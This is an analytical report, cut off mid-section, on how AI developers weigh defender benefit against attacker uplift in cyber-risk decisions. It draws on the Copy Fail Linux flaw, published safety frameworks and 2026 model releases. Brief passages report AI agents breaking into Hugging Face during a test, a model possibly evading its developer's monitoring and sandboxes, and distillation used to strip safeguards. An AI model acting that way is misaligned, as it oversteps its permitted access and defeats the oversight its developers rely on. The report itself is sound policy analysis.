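# Weighing Defender Benefit Against Attacker Uplift in AI Cyber Risk Decisions

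## What does it mean to weigh defender benefit against attacker uplift?

AI models that read and write software well can also find the mistakes in it. A mistake that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to forbid is called a vulnerability. Whoever finds one can report it so that someone repairs it, or write an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to break in. The model does much the same work in both cases. So releasing a model that is far better at this than the last one helps both attackers and the people who defend hospitals, banks and operating systems.

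AI companies' safety policies have mostly focused on how much a model helps attackers, and people disagree about how much its benefit to defenders should count. Some argue that a developer should subtract the expected gain to defenders from the expected gain to attackers, and should tolerate a dangerous capability, or release a dangerous model, if defenders gain more. In this report, benefit-netting means this subtraction. Others argue that nobody can estimate the defenders' gain well enough to subtract it, and that a company keen to release a model will always conclude that the gain is large.

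### One flaw, two uses

In April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine become "root", the account with complete control. Theori (2026), describing its own product, reports that its AI tool Xint Code found the flaw in one hour and that 732 bytes of code were enough to exploit it. According to SC Media, a Theori researcher, Taeyang Lee, was already studying how the kernel's cryptographic code handles cached data, and he used the tool to follow up on his own hunch.

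The Copy Fail flaw had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. As far as anyone has reported, it was a zero-day for all that time, meaning a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026) dates the report to the Linux security team to 23 March, the fix in the main kernel source to 1 April, and public disclosure to 29 April. A working exploit was on GitHub within 24 hours of disclosure. By 30 April there were reports of real attacks, and the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) put the number of known exploits at 91. On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Copy Fail to its list of flaws under active attack, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). CyberInsider (2026) reported that federal agencies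 had until 15 May to deal with it.

The fix took nine days to write. An agency that patched on the last permitted day installed it 44 days after it existed, and more than two weeks after anyone could download the exploit. This delay is part of the patch gap, the time between a flaw becoming known and the fix being installed on affected systems. The damage in the first days seems to have been modest. OffSeq's *Exploitation of 'Copy Fail' Linux Vulnerability Begins* relays press coverage that Microsoft had seen only limited exploitation, mostly people trying out the published code.

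Now suppose a criminal group had pointed a similar tool at the same code first. There would have been no report and no fix, and the group could have taken over almost any Linux machine on which it could get a foothold, for as long as it kept the flaw secret. With the same tool and the same flaw, the outcome depends on who uses the tool and whether machines are repaired before attackers reach them.

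A capable model speeds up the search for flaws and can help to write patches. It does much less to help an administrator schedule the reboot a patch requires, or to protect a machine that nobody maintains. This matters for the offence–defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee, in testimony titled *The AI Security Landscape*, that skilled attackers may once have found small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government not worth the effort, but that automation is likely to change that. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

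Attacker uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do with a model compared with the tools already available. Copy Fail shows that uplift is hard to measure even for a friendly user. There is no published comparison of how long Lee would have taken to find the flaw without Xint Code, or whether he would have found it at all, so the hour that Theori advertises is not enough to calculate his uplift. Defender benefit is the reduction in successful attacks or losses that comes from defenders using a model. Uplift describes an ability and benefit describes an outcome, so they can't be subtracted directly. Weighing them requires first converting uplift into expected harm, which means guessing how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets are defended.

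### Why developers measure capability

A developer sets its own rules for these decisions in its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

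A framework normally centres on a threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguished three kinds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model; the EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, whatever the model's benefits. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that a developer or regulator will not accept. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A cyber risk threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

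In principle, the risk threshold is the best of these, because harm is what everyone cares about. But Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for the time being, and to use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them, because they think nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can break into anything. Capability is harder to measure than computing power but easier to estimate than risk. A tester can give a model flawed software and see what it does, and the result tracks danger better than the size of the training run does. The Frontier Model Forum, in its report on managing cyber risk, gives much the same reasons for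 capability thresholds being the most common kind in its members' frameworks.

Those cyber thresholds tend to concern two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and running an attack from start to finish without a human. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a marker. (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and the more severe Critical.) The thresholds are less precise than they look, because several frameworks use terms like "significant" or "meaningful" uplift and leave the developer to judge what that means.

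A test of what a model can do leaves out defenders, which explains much of the later argument. Harm also depends on how many attackers want to use the model and how ready their targets are. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies were asking whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and largely ignoring how likely that was, and that this can make thresholds too strict, for instance where society has built up its defences. Anyone who thinks defenders matter therefore has to account for them elsewhere in the decision.

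### Gross, residual, marginal and net

People who argue about a model's "risk" are often talking about different quantities. To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer's new model would help criminals break into 100 companies a year if it had no restrictions.

Those 100 break-ins are the harm that the model's gross capability would allow. The developer then trains the model to refuse suspicious requests, monitors its users and bans the worst of them. Some criminals still manage 30 break-ins, which are the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. They could have carried out 20 of those with models and tools they already had, so the release adds ten, which is the marginal risk. Meanwhile, defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws that would otherwise have let criminals into 15 companies. The net risk is the risk the release adds minus the risk it removes by helping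 defenders. Here it is minus five, so the release makes the world slightly safer.

Small changes undo this favourable result. If slow patching means defenders save only six companies, the net risk is plus four. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, users can strip out the safeguards and the residual risk rises back towards 100. In a real case, nobody knows the two figures that decide the answer, which here are ten and 15.

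The third quantity, marginal risk, came out of the debate over open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, traces the idea to a policy brief that recommended comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology. In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, turned the recommendation into a six-step method. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, presents the evidence that open models add risk, assesses how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. The paper applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete.

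One of their worked cases was automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the models too, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open one. They made that judgement in early 2024, two years before Copy Fail, on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. The paper also states that the method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it has no mechanism for trading benefits against marginal risk, so the fourth quantity was not part of the original idea.

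The US government took up the concept in the same year. In a report written under an executive order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) defined marginal risks and marginal benefits side by side and recommended monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions. It also cautioned that comparing a model with what already exists does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones are available.

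Marginal risk can fall without a developer becoming any safer, because the baseline can change. If a rival of the invented developer releases a similar model, and criminals can then manage 28 of the 30 break-ins without the developer's help, the marginal risk drops from ten break-ins to two. Yet the developer has not improved its safeguards, and criminals have more tools than before. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope for a developer to use its own earlier open releases as the baseline. Still, the use of marginal risk has spread beyond open models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets marginal risk relative to competitors help justify a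 deployment.

Other analysts avoid the slope by choosing a different baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI, which yields a larger marginal risk for the same model. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still report very different marginal risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

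Whether net risk counts as risk depends on how risk is defined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. Benefits can therefore be subtracted when estimating risk under ISO 31000, but under Guide 51 they can be considered only when deciding how much harm to accept.

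### Three jobs for defender benefit

"The model helps defenders" can support three different decisions, and people slide between them easily.

Weighing defender benefit against attacker uplift can mean setting a higher threshold for unacceptable cyber ability, because ability below that threshold does enough good for defenders. Koessler and colleagues accept the general principle that greater benefits can justify a less strict threshold. A threshold applies to a whole class of models, including ones that nobody has built, so one success story is weak support for raising it. Raising it requires evidence that ability at that level tends to leave defenders better off across many kinds of target, and will continue to do so as attackers adapt. Other industries offer only a rough guide. Maritime regulators decided how much social benefit should accompany the risk of one death by borrowing a ratio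 from aviation, which has good statistics. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss most of the benefit of preventing break-ins.

A developer can also cite defender benefit to justify releasing a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Usually, the developer adds safeguards until it judges them adequate. Here it argues instead that the remaining danger is real but the benefit outweighs it. That argument requires an estimate of the model's net risk at the time of release, including how many defenders will use it, how quickly their fixes will reach real machines, and what attackers could have done without it. The argument is harder to trust because the developer makes it when the test results are in and the product is ready to sell. Koessler and colleagues list protection against this sort of motivated reasoning among the advantages of fixing an acceptable level of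 risk in advance.

The remaining decision is who gets access. Meserole told Congress that one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks is to let defenders use the new capabilities first, and he cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Both are forms of tiered access, in which developers give vetted users capabilities that they withhold from the general public. The aim is a defender's window, a limited period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. The 37 days between the private report of Copy Fail and its public announcement were a similar window on a small scale. A developer can defend this policy without claiming that a general release would do more good than harm, but it must show that its vetting keeps attackers out, that the chosen defenders actually make repairs, and that the window lasts long enough for those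 repairs to spread.

Evidence that supports one decision about access often doesn't support another. If a few dozen vetted companies used a model to fix thousands of flaws, that would be a good argument for having given those companies access. It would be weak evidence for a public release, where the users include criminals as well as administrators who patch late or never. Likewise, an objection to one decision may not apply to another. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a request to find a flaw is not in itself misuse, so a developer may be unable to tell defenders from attackers by their requests. That would weaken the case for tiered access, but someone could still argue that a general release favours defenders because there are more of them.

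Defenders' head start can also end early. Meserole described adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs and gains many of that model's abilities without its safeguards. If the rival then publishes its model, attackers can use it without vetting, however carefully the original developer chose its first users.

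## Do safety frameworks and laws let defender benefit offset cyber risk?

Published rules give developers very little basis for counting defenders' gains in their decisions about cyber risk. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its six members' cyber thresholds, only Meta's mentions defenders, and none includes a method for subtracting defender benefit from attacker uplift. Developers that promise to help defenders usually present that help as an addition to controls on a dangerous model, not as a reason to weaken them.

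Some of the wording is loose, however, and a company could fit defender benefit into it without announcing that it had done so.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The current version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It acknowledges at the outset that cyber capability can protect vulnerable systems as well as endanger them. It makes similar remarks about the other two areas, such as that biological capability could lead to cures, so it does not treat cyber as a special case.

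A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It might do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that would be useful in a real operation. A tester could check for these abilities without knowing how many hospitals have patched their servers.

OpenAI mentions defenders only in its reason for the threshold. It is concerned that removing these bottlenecks "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by greatly increasing the volume of attacks. I don't think this wording lets defender benefit offset the risk, because OpenAI doesn't ask anyone to check whether the balance has shifted. Once a model has the listed abilities, it needs the safeguards. If defenders used the same model to repair flaws as fast as attackers found them, the balance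 would hold and much of the reason for treating the model as High would disappear, but that is an argument for changing the threshold.

OpenAI also bases the High level on a risk that benefits to defenders can't offset. A model with this ability that could also act for long periods without direction might get around OpenAI's monitoring and its sandboxes (the isolated environments where it runs models). OpenAI could then lose the means to track any other risk.

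At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. It is also supposed to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, but this work does not replace or reduce the other requirements.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human involved. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's rationale for this threshold no longer includes the offence–defence balance. OpenAI worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

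This change of rationale weakens the case for netting. Average gains across thousands of defenders offer little reassurance if one attacker needs to succeed only once. An advocate of netting could fairly reply that defenders who had the model first would have closed many of the holes that attacker could use. But OpenAI ranks novel operations as the most serious threat partly because they are unpredictable, and if nobody can predict which holes an attacker will use, it is hard to be confident that defenders have closed the right ones.

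At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A large benefit to defenders would not end the halt. Version 2 of the framework doesn't specify those safeguards and controls, and its appendix illustrates only the High level. Other developers have made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable mitigations are ready.

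Under OpenAI's framework, one criterion for tracking a danger is that it be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes its advisers as assessing residual risk "net of safeguards". Neither use of "net" subtracts the benefit to defenders.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

Decisions about a model that reaches High go through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI lists four things for the group to consider:

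- how capable the model is in the area concerned
- what severe harm could follow, according to OpenAI's analysis of the threat
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work
- how much risk already exists because other companies have released models that cross the same thresholds

None of these is a benefit. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or different conditions of release. It should try to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, which is the closest this part of the framework comes to considering the downsides of caution.

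OpenAI's test for releasing a model is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means. Staff must identify the ways harm could come about, choose safeguards for each, and set a measure of effectiveness with a pass mark. The requirements don't include a figure for how much risk may remain. If OpenAI's reviewers call a remaining risk small enough, an outsider can't tell whether they would have said the same about an equally dangerous model that was useless to defenders.

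The group's role is also only advisory. Appendix B gives the final say, including on accepting any residual risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's process doesn't formally offset risks with benefits, but its framework doesn't stop the chief executive from doing so in the final decision. Appendix B doesn't mention benefits to defenders or anyone else, and it doesn't limit what the chief executive may consider when accepting a residual risk. A chief executive who thought a model would greatly help defenders could accept more risk for that reason without breaking any rule in the appendix.

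For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons, along with any other context about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive. If the benefit to defenders decided a release, this commitment would seem to require OpenAI to disclose that. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, for instance to protect intellectual property.

Defenders do matter indirectly in decisions about who gets access. OpenAI can argue that it has dealt with misuse because the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, because monitoring catches abusers in time, or because the people with access won't use it to cause severe harm. It calls the last argument "trust-based access" and supports it with identity checks, measures to stop banned users returning, and gradual expansion of the group. This argument is the framework's basis for tiered access to cyber capabilities.

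But the argument depends on users being trustworthy, not on how much good they do, so a vetted security firm that never repaired a flaw would satisfy it as well as one that repaired thousands. Defending a tiered release on the grounds that defenders will repair flaws adds a claim that OpenAI's framework neither requires nor tests.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI does allow itself to adjust the level of safeguards it requires in one situation, when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a release raises the risk in the world whatever OpenAI does, and it limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must then judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also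 keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

The invented developer from the previous section shows how much room this leaves. Its safeguards hold criminals to 30 break-ins a year out of a possible 100. If a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and criminals managed 60 break-ins a year with it, the developer could loosen its own safeguards until criminals managed 50 and still be stricter than the rival. If those criminals would otherwise have used the rival's model, the total number of break-ins would hardly change, so the developer could argue that it hadn't meaningfully increased the overall risk. Once it announced the change, it would meet all three conditions, and the next company to consider loosening its safeguards could cite two lax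 competitors.

This clause doesn't mention defender benefit, and only a rival's conduct can trigger the adjustment. But the phrase "overall risk of severe harm" could cover defender benefit. A company might argue that looser safeguards interrupt fewer legitimate security researchers, who then prevent more attacks, so overall risk falls even though some criminals gain. The clause doesn't specify whether overall risk includes attacks that defenders prevent. This seems to me the wording in the framework most open to offsetting risk with defender benefit.

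Other companies' models also affect ordinary decisions, because the existing level of risk is one of four factors the Safety Advisory Group considers for every release. The marginal-risk clause requires a public acknowledgement, but the list of factors doesn't. Under this wording, a rival's carelessness could make an OpenAI release look more acceptable without OpenAI having to announce that it had changed anything.

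### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. That is not quite a promise, but a reader in 2025 would reasonably have expected new rules before the first Critical model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an unreleased model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework. It cited Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the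 change as a rewrite of a document that dated mostly from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

The changes OpenAI described in August concerned its control over its own models, including stronger isolation for risky work and wider monitoring of what models do. The company gave no sign that it planned to change how it counts benefits to defenders, and no date for a new version.

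On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical, using the same two conditions as version 2 of the framework. The post linked to OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days, so it did not update the framework before it had a Critical model or before it released one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new steps such as safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves to each new stage. It does not announce a new version of the framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

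OpenAI could reasonably say that it had changed its practice without changing the document. It paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and from 7 August monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. It is less clear whether this met the instruction to halt. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation was going ahead under the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. That work was consistent with version 2 only if the new requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard rather than a stopgap. Version 2 doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify what form a Critical standard should take or where OpenAI must publish it.

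In its September post, OpenAI justified the release on the terms version 2 provides, saying that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It also called helping defenders find and fix flaws "a central pillar of our safety approach", but did not use this to excuse any remaining risk. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for legitimate defensive work, so at least on paper it gave up some defender benefit to reduce attacker uplift.

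### How other developers word their thresholds

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the six thresholds side by side, as worded in January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy the following month, so its row may be out of date. The comparison omits xAI, which is not a Forum member. For every company except OpenAI, the table's last two columns describe only the threshold, and other parts of the company's framework may address defenders.

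| Developer and level | What the model can do at this level | Does the threshold mention defenders? | Which decision do defenders affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | No, but the offence–defence balance is a reason for it | Access, where vetted users count as a safeguard |
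| OpenAI, Critical | Produce zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | No | None stated |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example with new chains of zero-day exploits | No | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No | None stated |
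| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically from start to finish | Only through the strength of the target | None stated |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them" | Yes | Setting the threshold |
| Microsoft, High | Give attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | No | None stated |
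| Microsoft, Critical | Help low-skilled attackers find and exploit major flaws, or help experts develop new attacks on hardened targets | No | None stated |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker, beyond what public research and tools offer, to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | No | None stated |

Defenders do not justify the release of a model that has crossed its threshold in any of these rows.

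Meta's Cyber 2 is the exception because it is an outcome threshold, defined by what happens in the world and not only by what the model can do. The same model could be above the threshold when defenders are slow and below it when they use AI to find and repair flaws sooner. Meta has in effect made the offence–defence balance part of the definition, while OpenAI only mentions it as a reason.

This still falls short of offsetting attacker uplift with defender benefit. Under Meta's wording, defenders' speed counts regardless of its cause, but the flaws a new model helps repair don't count in its favor. Other gains for defenders, such as quicker detection of intruders, don't count either. One very fast attacker could also satisfy the definition even if defenders had benefited more than attackers overall.

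It is also unclear when defenders have finished patching. A fix for the Linux flaw Copy Fail existed about four weeks before a public exploit appeared, but many machines still lacked it by then. Defenders were therefore well ahead of the exploit if "patch" means writing the fix, but not if it means installing it on the machines that need it. Meta's threshold can't be applied to such a case until someone chooses between these meanings, and installation is much closer to the harm people care about.

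Testing is also a problem, because a laboratory can find out whether a model discovers zero-days but can't easily find out whether the world's software maintainers would have discovered them sooner. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber ranges, the simulated networks where AI agents practise attacks, may miss real-world conditions because no defenders are present. A developer applying Meta's wording would have to rely on judgement for the defenders' side of the comparison.

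Several thresholds also take defences into account indirectly. Those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all refer to hardened or well-protected targets. As ordinary security improves, a target has to be better defended to count as hardened, so a model whose abilities stay the same may fall further short of the threshold. The Forum reports limited agreement about what counts as a security best practice, so companies can't be sure they are measuring against the same targets.

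Google DeepMind's threshold is closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how well people defend themselves. Someone could try to account for defenders' use of the model when calculating that harm, but the wording doesn't suggest this because it refers to harm resulting from the model's help with attacks. Amazon makes a marginal-risk comparison between its model and public research and tools, so a rival's open-weight release could put Amazon's model below the threshold even if that release didn't help defenders.

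### The Forum's instruction to weigh defender benefits

These thresholds rarely mention defenders, yet in the same report the Frontier Model Forum writes that "firms must also weigh and consider defender benefits that their models provide" when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. The Forum's reason is that many cyber capabilities are inherently dual-use.

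The report doesn't specify what counts as a benefit, what unit to measure it in, or how to compare it with uplift. It also doesn't specify whether a large enough benefit would let a company set aside a threshold or relax a safeguard, or would only affect how the company releases the model. These effects are very different, and nobody knows how to estimate the benefit they would depend on. The report's "must" has no legal force because the Forum is an industry body describing what it calls an emerging consensus among its members.

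The report's testing advice focuses on attack. The Forum names five offensive abilities that may show a model has reached a threshold: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining greater privileges inside a system, and attacking hardened targets autonomously. The public benchmarks it lists are also offensive. A company could follow every recommendation about evidence in the report and still have no data about defenders.

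Some of the methods could produce data on defender benefit. The Forum describes controlled trials that compare people who have AI help with people who rely on other tools. Researchers could run the same trials with defenders, for instance by timing how long each group takes to find and fix a set of flaws. They could also use a cyber range to test how well a model detects an intrusion. These tests would measure ability rather than outcomes, but they would at least give a company something to weigh against attacker uplift.

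Elsewhere in the report, the Forum lists help for defenders among the possible mitigations, including the development of defensive systems and research, and a programme that gives vetted defenders enhanced capabilities. I think this classification matters more in practice than the sentence about weighing. The Forum wants developers to verify that their mitigations reduce risk to acceptable levels. If a defensive programme counts as a mitigation, then the attacks it prevents reduce the residual risk, and the developer has subtracted the benefit from the risk without describing its decision as a trade-off. A reader of the final figure for risk after mitigations might assume that it reflects only refusals, monitoring and bans.

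There is a sensible case for this classification. Fixing a flaw is as good a way to prevent an attack as refusing to help the attacker, and often better, because the fix also stops attackers who use other models. But a developer can test its refusals before release, while the effect of a defensive programme depends on what thousands of other organisations do afterwards. The Forum warns that advanced defensive tools may reach only well-resourced organisations, and that vetting is difficult because people can fabricate credentials and insiders at trusted organisations may misuse their access. Combining refusals and defensive programmes in one residual-risk figure would hide which part had been tested.

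The Forum also writes that some frameworks mention AI's effect on defenders and how this changes the risk assessment. It doesn't name them, though that part of the report links only to Anthropic's policy. The Forum lists risk-benefit trade-offs among its continuing work. It says that developers can be open about their thresholds and how they reach decisions, but that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires cybersecurity experts, policymakers and other stakeholders, along with suitable governance structures. So the companies' own industry body holds that firms must weigh defender benefits but shouldn't settle the result alone. It doesn't propose a body that could settle it, or an interim rule for models that are ready before anyone does.

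### Public commitments and laws

Many of these frameworks follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers signed voluntarily at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies agreed to identify and manage "intolerable" risks from advanced models and to document publicly how they would do so. The Forum describes a framework in line with the commitments as one that identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether models have reached them, and adds safeguards where a model could otherwise enable serious harm. This description doesn't include estimating benefits. Calling a risk intolerable also suggests that benefits can't offset it, although a company could reply that it has to look at the whole situation before deciding which risks are intolerable.

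The most useful evidence about binding rules is how a regulated company explains its compliance. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models under the EU AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach.

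The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary one. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its cyber risks include making attacks easier for newcomers and more damaging, for example by automating the discovery of flaws. Of its three cyber tiers, the middle one resembles High but adds a reference to uplift for small organisations, and the top one repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. The top tier omits the instruction to halt development, which appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

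Under this document, OpenAI decides whether a residual risk is acceptable based on the scale and probability of harm, given its safeguards. It adds safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If the residual risk is too high, it doesn't release the model until further mitigations reduce the risk. Neither the cyber tiers nor the acceptance test includes defender benefit, so OpenAI's published case for complying with the California and EU rules doesn't depend on it.

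These rules don't necessarily forbid the argument that defender benefit offsets risk. A company may leave out an argument because it doesn't need it, and a regulator may read the rules differently from the companies it regulates. The reference to probability also allows some defender benefit to count. Suppose defenders use a model to repair the control software of a power grid. The chance of a billion-dollar attack on that grid goes down, and a developer could include the reduction in its estimate without mentioning a benefit. But it could not easily offset a disaster in one place with many small thefts prevented elsewhere, because the definition concerns harm from a single incident. A rule framed this way leaves more room for defensive work on the particular systems at risk than for a general claim that defenders gain more than attackers.

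The California and EU rules are the only ones OpenAI says the document serves. It therefore doesn't show whether New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, leaves room for defender benefit.

OpenAI requires itself to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. Under such a rule, a developer that relied on defenders, for example by assuming that hospitals would install security patches within two weeks, would have to record that assumption, and someone could later check how long the hospitals took.

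## How were models rated High or Critical for cyber released in 2026?

Written policies give developers little basis for counting defenders' gains, but a company under pressure to ship may reason differently. Four releases in 2026 are the best evidence of what companies did: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November. There is no sign that either company calculated a net risk for any of them. When OpenAI released a model to the public, it argued that safeguards had already made the risk small enough. Both companies relied much more on defenders' needs to justify giving vetted customers access that the public didn't have.

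### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI began preparing for a High model before it had one. Capture-the-flag challenges, commonly used to test hacking ability, require a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might reach High.

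On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model met the definition. The rating counted only potential harm, not benefits to defenders. A precaution like this is hard to combine with subtracting benefits from harms, because undemonstrated benefits could cancel out the undemonstrated harm that justified it.

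In describing its general approach, OpenAI said that defenders are often outnumbered and short of resources, and that it wanted its models to give them a significant advantage. It was already testing Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for flaws and proposes patches, and it planned to scan some non-commercial open-source projects for free. It also promised an advisory council that would include experienced defenders.

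OpenAI described training the model to refuse clear abuse, monitoring that could block an answer or send the request to a less capable model, and having outside specialists try to get past these safeguards. It conceded that no system could guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

That concession matters more than the advocacy. A stricter filter stops more defenders as well as more attackers, so when OpenAI chose how strict to make its filter, it was already accepting some risk in exchange for some benefit. Reviewers could then call the residual risk small without asking how much of it OpenAI had accepted to avoid obstructing defenders.

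OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex to ease this trade-off. Under the programme, OpenAI checks who a customer is and then permits security work that it refuses to do for others. In December it was still unsure which abilities to offer everyone and which to reserve for vetted users, and it has changed the division several times since.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected firms through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. High and Critical are OpenAI's levels, so they don't apply to this model.

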